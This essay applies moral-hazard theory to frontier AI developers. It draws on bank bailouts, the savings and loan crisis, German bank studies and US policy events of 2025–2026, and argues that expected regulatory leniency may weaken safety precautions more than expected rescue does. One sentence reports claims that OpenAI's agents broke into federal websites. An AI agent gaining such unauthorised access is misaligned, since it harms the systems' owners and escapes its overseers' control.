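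AI developers have high charter value. According to Trout's figures from 2025, investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times. Nearly all of that value lay in future profits, which a regulator could destroy by closing the company. In the model Trout draws on, firms that mainly fear ruin through an accident can take even more care than society would want. But for start-ups that fear falling behind more than they fear an accident, a high valuation may be a reason to hurry.

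A promise of rescue after an accident would add little to charter value, because accidents are rare. If the developer in the worked example has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic accident over its lifetime, a promise to save half the equity would add about $30 billion to its $600 billion share value. In an accident, the owners would then lose half of $630 billion, or $315 billion, compared with $600 billion if they expected no rescue. To keep them as careful as before, the promise would have to double the company's value, which it could do only by bringing in far more funding or business in normal times.

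Protection against dangers that a bank does not cause is more promising. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999; published in a finance journal in 2003) showed that a central bank can reduce risk by committing in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe economic shock. Because a bank cannot cause a recession by lending carelessly, the promise makes its future more secure without protecting it from its own mistakes, so it has more to lose by making them. In later work, Cordella and colleagues stress that this result depends on the danger being outside the bank's control.

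A state might therefore make an AI developer more careful by promising to help it through a financial crash or a sudden shortage of chips, but not by promising to help after a disaster that the developer's own model caused. The two kinds of event could be hard to tell apart. After a cyberattack that used its model, a developer could blame the criminals, a careless customer or a foreign government, and officials might have to decide whether to rescue it before they knew who was responsible.

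Public anger could make a rescue less likely, since Trout considers a regulatory backlash and a bailout partly incompatible. He cites the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, after which Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The owners in the worked example skip the tests only if they think the chance of rescue is above two in three. If a backlash ruled out any rescue, a one-in-three chance of a backlash would therefore be enough to make them test.

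But a government could both support a developer and restrict it. If hospitals and the armed forces depended on a developer's models, officials might pay to keep those models running while forbidding the company to train new ones. The owners would lose much of their expected growth but keep part of their equity, so they would have less to fear from an accident than owners who expected to lose everything.

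## The case that lenient regulation is the larger danger

A government can bail out a developer only after a loss, but a regulator can penalize one beforehand. It might fine a developer for skipping a required test, or halt a model's release until the developer runs the test. These penalties give the developer a reason to take care even if no accident ever happens. If it expects the regulator not to enforce the rules, it loses that reason, whatever kind of accident the test guards against. Expected forbearance can therefore weaken precautions against an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, even though a promised bailout would be worthless in either case.

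The case for restraining firms before an accident predates AI. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared safety rules with lawsuits after the harm. Rules work better when a firm could not pay the damages it would owe or when its victims might never sue, while lawsuits work better when firms understand their risks better than officials do. An AI catastrophe could easily meet both conditions for rules, though developers also know far more about their models than any regulator does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favors using both, because lawsuits come after the harm and cannot prevent all of it.

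### A sanction in the worked example

Adding a regulator to the worked example takes one more term. Owners will now pay for a precaution when

*c* < *d* × *B* + *r* × *H*,

where *r* is the chance that the regulator halts the developer for skipping the precaution, and *H* is what the halt would cost the owners. A developer that takes the precaution faces no halt.

Suppose a $2 billion precaution guards against an accident that no state could reverse and that would do $5,000 billion of harm to other people. It lowers the probability of the accident by 0.2 percentage points, so it is worth $10 billion to society. Owners with $600 billion at stake gain only $1.2 billion from it, so they refuse. If refusing carries a 50 percent chance of a halt that costs them $3 billion, the precaution also saves them an expected $1.5 billion. Their total gain is then $2.7 billion, and they take the precaution.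 If enforcement becomes a quarter as likely, the expected saving falls to $0.375 billion and the total gain to $1.575 billion, so they refuse again.

Nobody in this example expects a rescue. To compare the two kinds of protection, suppose instead that the accident is survivable and that a bailout might save half the owners' equity. The precaution is then worth the following amounts to them:

| | 50% chance of a halt | 12.5% chance of a halt |
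|---|---|---|
| No rescue expected | $2.7 billion: take it | $1.575 billion: skip it |
| Half the equity saved | $2.1 billion: take it | $0.975 billion: skip it |

Here leniency, but not rescue, changes the decision, though that depends on the precaution. The tests in the earlier example were worth $3 billion to owners who expected no rescue. With a regulator added, those owners would still test if they expected only leniency ($3.375 billion) or only a rescue ($3 billion). They would stop if they expected both, because the tests would then be worth $1.875 billion. Leniency does the most damage to precautions that owners have little reason of their own to take. Where owners have more reason, expecting both leniency and rescue can lead them to skip a precaution they would take if they expected only one.

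Sanctions can also persuade some managers whom the fear of an accident does not. A halt would come within months, so a manager who counted only half of the reduction in accident risk would still count the halt in full. That manager would value the 0.2-point precaution at $0.6 billion for the lower accident risk plus $1.5 billion for the lower risk of a halt, and would approve it. An overconfident founder who thought the precaution a tenth as effective at preventing accidents as it is would value it at $1.62 billion and refuse it, unless the halt cost more than about $3.8 billion.

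### Penalties in a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a more extreme version of the argument. Two players race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deployment, *π* the chance that the system is safe, and *D* what a catastrophe would cost each player. If the winner takes the whole prize, the leader expects

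*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe appears in both, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Each prefers to lead as soon as *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* may be.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid the danger for a while by holding back, and a greater hazard does slow the race. But if developers believe they are in the kind of race Tan models, something other than fear of catastrophe will have to restrain them.

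Tan proposes a penalty that only the leader would pay. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, so the leader would deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. He calculates that the deposit would have to equal 2*D* to make the leader weigh both players' losses, and concedes that no company or state could put up that much.

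In his algebra, however, the developer pays the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If a developer were certain to forfeit the deposit for uncertified deployment, as his proposal implies, the same steps give a required deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D*. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, that is a tenth of *D* instead of twice *D*. It is still an enormous sum when *D* stands for global ruin, and it would have to double to have the same effect if developers expected the regulator to waive the penalty half the time.

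Tan also accepts that a developer might forfeit any deposit it could afford if it thought winning would bring lasting dominance. The regulator would need the power to stop such a developer from deploying, since the threat of losing a deposit would not be enough.

### The savings and loan crisis

Regulatory forbearance went badly in the American savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates. When rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, although some of that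 came from thrifts that failed later, when property markets collapsed.

The thrifts' federal insurer had only $6.3 billion in reserves and could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. Regulators instead cut the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent, and let them spread certain losses over ten years while counting the remainder as an asset. Congress allowed thrifts to lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. Edward Kane, an economist who had warned about the insurer's finances, called the insolvent thrifts "zombies". In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987), he blamed both the insurer and Congress, which had denied the insurer the staff and money to deal with these thrifts.

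*How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) defines capital forbearance as allowing a lender to stay open without promptly replacing its missing capital. On average, the thrifts that regulators dealt with between 1980 and 1988 had already been insolvent for about 18 months. During those months, their owners had a strong incentive to gamble. For example, a hypothetical thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer pays $10 million. If the thrift stays open, the owners can put everything into property loans that are equally likely to end up worth $130 million or $40 million. The loans are worth $85 million on average, less than the assets they replace, but the owners' expected payoff rises from zero to $15 million, while the insurer's expected payment rises from $10 million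 to $30 million.

Some of these gambles succeeded. Kane and Yu count 747 recoveries from insolvency between 1986 and 1989, against 685 new insolvencies. But the owners kept most of the gains, while the insurer bore the losses of thrifts that never recovered. Zombie thrifts also hurt healthy competitors by paying depositors higher interest rates, which narrowed profit margins across the industry.

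Researchers still disagree about how much of the cost to blame on forbearance. George Benston and Mike Carhill, using the same financial reports, concluded that leniency had saved taxpayers money because many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. Kane and Yu found that waiting for up to a year would have paid off about half the time, before counting indirect costs. They objected mainly to waiting without a limit.

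### Leniency towards firms that are not failing

The zombie thrifts are an imperfect guide to AI developers. Their owners gambled because they had nothing left to lose, and forbearance helped them by keeping their firms open. A developer worth $600 billion has a lot to lose, but it benefits from leniency immediately, by saving the cost of a test and releasing its model sooner. The thrifts also had insured deposits, so their behaviour was a response to a state guarantee as well as to lenient regulators.

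A natural experiment helps to separate these influences. In 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Two field agents remained to supervise nearly 500 thrifts. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compares federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts under the same rules elsewhere. After the move, the share of assets in risky property investments rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts lent about 250 staff for an intensive round of examinations. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change.

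Deposit insurance was the same in every district, so it cannot explain the difference. Insolvency alone cannot explain it either, because thrifts with more capital reacted as strongly as those with less. However, most thrifts had very little capital by then, so even the stronger ones were much closer to failure than a developer funded by shares. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the affected thrifts grew faster and became more likely to fail.

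Healthier firms can also take more risk when regulation is lenient. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 US bank holding companies before and after a 2018 law that freed some large banks from certain rules. The freed banks then took more risk, became more profitable and spent less on compliance. Their position is closer to an AI developer's, since they gained from leniency while still in business. But none of these lenders could cause the kind of catastrophe that AI developers might, and accident rates at politically connected firms in hazardous industries are a more direct test of physical safety.

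The thrifts' regulators could overstate a thrift's capital with generous accounting, but outsiders could recalculate it. No comparable number measures how safe an AI model is, so outsiders would find it harder to tell that a regulator had lowered its standards. Skipped tests can also go unnoticed for longer than a thrift's bad loans, which tended to show up within a few years.

### Two kinds of protection compared

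AI Now's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* describes regulatory changes and public funds as a bailout that has already begun. Both favour the industry, but they affect how careful developers are in different ways.

| | Expected bailout | Expected forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Lenders first; owners and managers if the terms spare them | The firm and its owners, even if it never has an accident |
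| When it acts | After a loss | As soon as the firm skips a precaution |
| Which harms it covers | Those that leave a firm to save and a state to save it | Any harm that the restraint guards against |
| How visible it is | Usually public, because officials must find money or credit | Often hidden, as when an inspection never takes place |
| How easily the state can withdraw it | Hard to rule out in advance | Possible in law at any time, but firms resist |

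The difference in visibility gives politicians a reason to prefer leniency. The FDIC reports that during the thrift crisis, the Treasury and the White House budget office favoured forms of forbearance that would not immediately increase the federal deficit. If a minister exempts an AI developer from a safety test, the exemption does not appear in a budget, even if the public takes on $10 billion of expected harm, as in the worked example.

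Withdrawing leniency from the thrifts proved difficult. When regulators tried to tighten the rules in 1984, the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fiercely opposed the change. Congress later ended a generous accounting treatment that regulators had encouraged, and its removal pushed a number of thrifts into or close to insolvency. Many sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for three of them. An AI developer that had built its products around a lenient rule might also fight to keep it. A stricter rule would come too late for any model the developer had already published for anyone to download.

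### Doubt, bad rules and surprise

Regulators can be lenient because they are honestly unsure how serious a problem is. Many officials in the early 1980s believed that the thrifts' losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They were partly right, since many traditional thrifts returned to profit in 1983. The FDIC was also lenient towards some savings banks it insured, with better results. The national commission attributed this partly to limits on the banks' growth and less use of accounting tricks.

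AI regulators have even more to be unsure about. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that regulators lack expertise. They therefore recommend beginning mostly with broad principles and adding detailed rules later. They pair this with close oversight, because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. A regulator's good faith does not change the owners' incentives. Owners who see a 12.5 percent chance of a halt will skip the precaution whether officials are unsure, short of staff or friendly to the industry.

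A more serious problem for this view is that strict enforcement of a bad rule can make a developer less safe. In the worked example, removing the threat of a halt is worth $1.5 billion to the owners, so they would spend $1.4 billion on a useless test to do it. If the specialists who run useful tests also had to run this one, they might drop a useful one. Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The thrifts' examiners had this problem because their job was to check whether lenders complied with regulations, not whether they were sound. Until 1987 the examiners could not even grade loans by how likely they were to be repaid.

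Relief from penalties can also be useful when firms earn it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage valuable innovation. They conclude that in some situations a firm that meets safety standards should face no liability. Unlike forbearance, this protection depends on the firm having taken care first. It also requires a regulator that can set sensible standards. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining rules with liability is generally better than relying on either alone.

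Finally, much of what looks like forbearance may be weak regulation. If a developer expected a strict regulator and met a lenient one, the leniency did not cause its carelessness, at least the first time. A developer that no rule ever covered received no forbearance, because there was no rule to waive. The thrifts in the Dallas district took advantage of their supervisors' resignations, but nobody had decided to be lenient, so even they do not clearly show moral hazard in response to forbearance.

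Expected forbearance also fits the definition of moral hazard less neatly than a bailout does. When a regulator waives a halt that would cost a developer $3 billion, nobody else pays the $3 billion. The public instead bears a higher risk of an accident, which the developer imposes because it expects officials to allow it. Calling this moral hazard would require evidence that the developer already expected leniency when it reduced its care, for instance because it believed its models were too important to national security for anyone to halt them.

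More inspectors and better tests would help where regulation is weak, but they would help less if developers expected politicians to overrule the inspectors. Kane wanted the thrifts' insurer to threaten undercapitalised lenders with takeover well before they became insolvent, and the 1991 banking law similarly limited regulators' discretion to wait. A comparable rule for AI would automatically halt a release when a developer missed a required safeguard, so officials would have to act publicly to let the release go ahead.

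## What developers have reason to expect from governments

A developer deciding whether to take a precaution has to estimate how likely the state is to rescue it and how likely a regulator is to halt it, based on what officials say and do. Since late 2025, American officials have often ruled out a rescue, but their signals about restraining developers have been much harder to read.

### The refusals

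The idea of an AI bailout became a public issue on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's Sarah Friar spoke of a government "backstop". She supported a government guarantee that would help AI companies keep up their spending on chips, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Dataconomy quotes her as saying the government understood that AI was "almost a national strategic asset". Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments".

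The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The country had at least five major frontier developers, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place (quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not being considered (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Altman denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, but his denial did not rule out other government support. OpenAI had recently asked the government to extend its manufacturing incentives to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

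By late 2026 Democrats were refusing as well. On 29 October, 13 House members led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies. The resolution (Casar, 2026) rejects emergency loans, debt guarantees and capital injections for AI companies and for financial firms that have lent to them. It also rejects "exceptional regulatory support" for companies facing collapse, which would rule out the kind of forbearance that kept insolvent thrifts open. Days later Democrats won control of Congress, and Manríquez (2026) expects Waters to chair the House committee that oversees banks.

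Senator Adam Schiff (2026) followed on 19 November, writing that "No AI company is too big to fail" and promising that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout. According to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), he planned to introduce his own resolution, the first in the Senate, when Congress returned.

The House resolution is a non-binding statement of opinion, and it lapses in January 2027 unless the House adopts it first. Casar's own list of the 2008 rescues shows why such an opinion might matter little. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, the FDIC guaranteed bank debt, and the Federal Reserve opened special lending programmes. Agencies did much of this with powers they already had. Congress has since narrowed some of those powers, but the resolution would not narrow them further.

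### What a refusal is worth

It is easy for a politician to rule out a bailout while no company needs one. Refusing is harder once a company is failing, just as it is hard to refuse flood protection once the houses in Kydland and Prescott's example stand on the flood plain. According to the Open Markets Institute, officials in 2008 first rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, then the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the insurer AIG and finally Wall Street as a whole, because they feared that inaction would wreck the economy. New Consensus, which opposes another bailout, also cites the bank rescues of 2023 and concludes that the government has implicitly promised to rescue large companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren was also unconvinced by Sacks. Less than two weeks after his post, she wrote to him asking about plans to support AI companies with public money, as the Senate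 Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) reports.

Sacks did cite the number of rival developers as a reason, though, and a refusal is easier to believe when the government would gain little by breaking it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, made a related point in November 2026 after a sharp fall in technology shares. He said in an interview, reported in Chinese by Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026), that rich companies already hold shares and debt in weaker ones and could buy or fund a company in trouble.

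Both arguments assume that one company's failure would not spread. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail without bringing down the rest of the industry, because so many data centre, chip and software companies depend on deals with it. A leaked Treasury analysis also warned of "significant risk" to the whole economy from AI companies, according to Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026). In October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed the idea of a systemic danger (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). If his analysts are right, he would find out during a crisis, when it is hardest to keep refusing a rescue.

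Sacks's argument applies better to an accident caused by one developer's model than to a market crash, because the other developers would still have their models, staff and computers. Leicht doubts there would be a bailout because AI companies employ few people, most of them in a state that does not decide elections, because other firms could use their data centres and engineers, and because the industry is unpopular. These reasons would be stronger after such an accident, and the company responsible would be even less popular than the rest of the industry. Its owners would be unwise to count on getting their money back unless the accident discredited every developer or the government could not do without that company's models.

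Still, most of the refusals were not about accidents. Sacks was answering a question about the financing of data centres, and Schiff's planned resolution concerns "speculative bets" on the AI boom. Bessent came closer to addressing accidents in September 2026, after safety researchers had publicly discussed the risk of human extinction. He said on television that the labs wanted the government to take over their liability, and that "we will not do that". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports his view that the companies must answer for the harm their systems do. This refusal to cap liability leaves open whether the government would keep a guilty developer in business with contracts, or pay victims without recovering the money from the developer.

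A government's refusal to rescue developers can increase what owners are willing to pay for safety tests, even if nobody fully believes it. If the past year's statements led the owners in the first worked example to lower their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 30 percent to 10 percent, the most they would pay for the tests would rise from $2.55 billion to $2.85 billion.

### The state as a shareholder

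Some of the officials who were ruling out bailouts were also discussing whether the government should own part of the industry. On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed reports of such talks and described a plan in which the American public "becomes a partner with the companies". Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that White House officials had been talking to Altman about it for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay a dividend to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a much larger public stake of 50 percent in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump remarked that the two of them were not that far apart on economics.

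In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued the stake at $42.6 billion and added that the talks were at an early stage and that a deal might need an act of Congress. Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 percent too, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", and both Anthropic and the administration later denied having discussed a government stake in the company.

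In the autumn, a government stake in the AI labs was still only a possibility. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

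Owning shares in a company could make a government slower to restrain it, because the government would lose money by doing so. In the earlier example, a halt cost the developer's owners $3 billion and enforced a precaution worth $10 billion to society. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $150 million by ordering the halt, and one with 50 percent would lose $1.5 billion. Both losses seem small compared with the $10 billion benefit, so either government should still order the halt.

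But people see the share price fall on the day of a halt, and they never see the accident it prevented. A president who boasts of the government's profit on Intel would find it somewhat hard to explain why he had cut the value of a similar holding. Households that received a dividend might also object, though not strongly if the stake were 5 percent, since OpenAI's donation would come to a little over $300 per household. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same conflict between the state's roles as owner and regulator.

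The effect of government ownership on the chance of a rescue depends on how many developers the government owns shares in. A government that owned shares in OpenAI alone would lose money if OpenAI's customers left for its rivals, and might support the company to protect its investment. If it owned 5 percent of every leading developer, gains on the others would offset much of its loss on any one, so it would have less reason to rescue a careless developer. But it would have more to lose from any rule that slowed the whole industry. Altman's broader version of the plan might therefore make a bailout less likely but lenient regulation more likely.

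Owning shares can also give the state more information about a company and a say in its decisions. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* proposes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. Such a commission could in principle use what it learned as an owner to stop a company from releasing a model before finishing its tests, without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law.

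Much would depend on the terms of the government's stake. Officials holding shares without votes or a board seat would learn little that a regulator could not find out by asking. A government may also want influence for purposes other than safety. Deutscher mentions as a precedent the U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures. A government with a similar right over an AI developer might keep popular or strategically useful models running when the company would rather withdraw them.

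### Signs of leniency

US states have passed most of the country's AI laws, so federal attempts to override them matter a good deal to a developer's chance of facing a strict regulator. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* objected that the bill was far too broad, probably conflicted with the Constitution and would lead to years of lawsuits. The US Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

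An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress was still debating AI regulation in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft plan for AI, and the party was split between members who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. The Democrats' victory in November makes a federal law that favors the industry less likely, but it does not make a strict one likely, because Trump can veto it.

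Limits on liability have also met resistance. The RISE Act, a June 2025 Senate bill, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published technical details of their models. More than a year later, Bessent was still telling the labs that they would get no liability shield.

Bessent did not offer to regulate the labs instead, saying they "can slow down any time they want to". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called safety concerns a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), and in the October interview he repeated that regulation could put companies out of business. A developer that believed both men would expect few federal demands before a disaster and lawsuits after it. Shavell's argument implies that the threat of lawsuits is less effective than regulation at making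 a developer careful when the damage from a catastrophe would exceed what the developer could pay.

When the interviewers asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into federal websites, however, the president warned that companies could face penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them". He named no rule or penalty, and added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

### Restraint, but for what?

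The government has shown that it can be very hard on an AI developer, and its longest fight has been with Anthropic. By March 2026, the company and the Pentagon were in a standoff over the military's access to the company's models, as *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (2026) describes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restriction, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

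Courts have disagreed about the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

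This was severe, but the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on a safeguard. Whatever one thinks of the military's reasons, the case gives no developer a motive to test its models more carefully. The sanction formula from the previous section can show why. It assumed that a developer which took the precaution would be left alone. If there is some chance of a penalty either way, the owners will take the precaution when

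*c* < *d* × *B* + (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *H*,

where *r*₁ is the chance of the penalty if they skip the precaution and *r*₀ is the chance if they take it. Only the difference counts. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of a $3 billion penalty whatever it does will expect to lose $0.6 billion and will be no more careful for it. If the penalty is likelier for companies that keep a safeguard, *r*₀ is larger than *r*₁, and the fear of the government becomes a reason to drop the safeguard.

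The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is closer to a safety measure. In mid-October 2026 the commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic thought it might face costs and changes to how it designs its models.

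An inquiry into incidents at least leaves careless developers worse off than careful ones. But the commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and the clearest case of deception is a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then leaves it out. A developer could reduce the risk of such a case by keeping its promises, but also by promising less, for instance by making its safety framework vaguer. The commission has not yet penalised anyone, so developers do not know which failures it would treat as unlawful.

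The Commerce Department also imposed export controls on an Anthropic model, then lifted them around the start of July. These episodes give a developer good reason to fear the federal government, but much less reason to think that better testing would protect it. A developer could reasonably expect that the federal government would not regularly check whether it had taken a given precaution. In the formula's terms, the chance of some penalty is well above zero, but *r*₁ − *r*₀ may be close to zero.

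### What developers themselves seem to expect

Altman has spoken most openly about rescue. Three weeks before Friar's interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something becomes large enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", and that he expected it to play this role for AI because of AI's economic importance. He did not want the government to write the insurance policies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

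After Friar's retraction, Sam Altman wrote that if OpenAI made bad business decisions and could not fix them, "we should fail", and other companies would carry on. He made an exception for catastrophes, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country, where only a government could respond. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) summarises this as accepting a state role as insurer of last resort.

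Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects state help in the kind of accident that safety precautions are meant to prevent. For this expectation to create moral hazard, he would also have to expect OpenAI's shareholders to keep their money, which he did not say. If the state only restored services and paid victims what OpenAI could not, the shareholders would have as much reason to be careful as they would without state help.

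There is less evidence that developers expect forbearance. Bessent says the labs asked for a liability shield, and a company that was sure of escaping lawsuits would not need one. Amodei has called for the US government to help make safety standards legally binding, and Altman has asked for government guardrails. These requests could be sincere, or the companies might want rules that bind their rivals, or they might think rules are coming and prefer to help write them. None of these motives fits easily with a firm belief that nobody will ever restrain them. Still, a company can ask for rules in public while privately planning for a world without them, and there is no public record of what boards assume when they approve a release.

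### How far this is an American matter

Rescuing a developer would mostly fall to the US government, because most of the leading developers are American and few other governments could afford to save them. Other governments might still want to help. Leicht notes that many of them rely on deals with OpenAI for software and data centres, which gives them a stake in its survival. They could offer contracts or investment, or press the US government to act. France might likewise want to save Mistral, and could more easily afford to.

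Regulation of AI developers depends less on a single government than protection does. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based, and American states can pass their own laws unless Congress or the courts stop them. A developer that expects leniency from the White House might therefore still test a model properly to sell it in Europe or California. But a foreign regulator can usually do no more than keep a model out of its own market, and would find it much harder to regulate a model that an American company used only internally.

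## Whether guaranteed banks took more risk

Altman expects the state to step in after some AI catastrophes, but that expectation creates moral hazard only if it changes what his company does. Economists have studied for decades whether state protection leads banks to take more risk, and their results conflict. Brandao-Marques and colleagues found more risk-taking where governments gave banks more support, while Pernell and Jung more often found less risk-taking where support was greater.

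Governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so rescued banks would look riskier than other banks even if their managers had never expected a rescue. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether guarantees lead banks to take more risk. Researchers instead look for events, such as an election or a change in the law, that change a bank's chance of rescue without changing its risk in any other way.

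### German banks that could expect help

Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, used regional politics for this purpose. They studied all 3,517 German banks between 1995 and 2006 and identified those in distress from central bank records. A bank was in distress if it would not have survived without support. About 8 percent were in distress in an average year. Roughly three quarters of these received new capital, and the rest merged with healthier banks.

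Dam and Koetter began with the distressed banks and estimated how the chance of rescue depended on each bank's finances and on regional circumstances, including state elections, the parties in power and the local record of past rescues. Rescues were rarer around elections, apparently because voters disliked them. They then used these estimates to predict the chance of rescue for every bank, healthy or not, and checked whether banks with a better chance got into distress more often. In symbols,

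*π* = Φ(*αX* + *βZ*) and *P* = Φ(*γπ* + *κX*),

where *π* is the expected chance of rescue, *P* is the probability of distress, *X* stands for the characteristics of the bank and its economy, and *Z* stands for the regional circumstances. The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *γ* is above zero, banks that can expect a rescue take more risk.

Banks with a higher expected chance of rescue took more risk. In the published version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), a rise of two standard deviations in that chance increased the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent, or by about two fifths. Two standard deviations is a big change, which in one of the working paper's estimates took the expected chance of rescue from 38 to 89 percent.

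The method works only if *Z* affects rescues and not risk itself. That is debatable in Germany, where local politicians often sit on banks' supervisory boards and could influence lending as well as rescues. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) offer some reassurance in *The Political Economy of Decentralization*. In 148 cases of distress at savings banks, which local governments own, they found no link between the timing of distress and local elections, although local politicians were about 30 percent less likely to organise a rescue themselves in the year before an election. But banks rescued by local politicians lent more to politically connected firms afterwards, so politics can affect lending in other ways. Dam and Koetter's result held when they left out the savings banks, which partly addresses this concern.

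The study is an uncertain guide to AI developers for two reasons. The rescue money came from funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the state, and the result came mainly from cooperative banks, which belong to their depositors. Dam and Koetter found no effect among banks with the legal form of a public company, the group most like a developer with outside shareholders, but these made up only 4 percent of the sample, too few to support much of a conclusion.

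Dam and Koetter also found that expected rescue had less effect on distress where supervisors had intervened in a bank's management, for example by limiting what a manager could decide. The effect was also smaller, though to a lesser extent, where supervisors had imposed fines. Warnings made no difference. This fits the argument that a credible sanction can offset an expected bailout.

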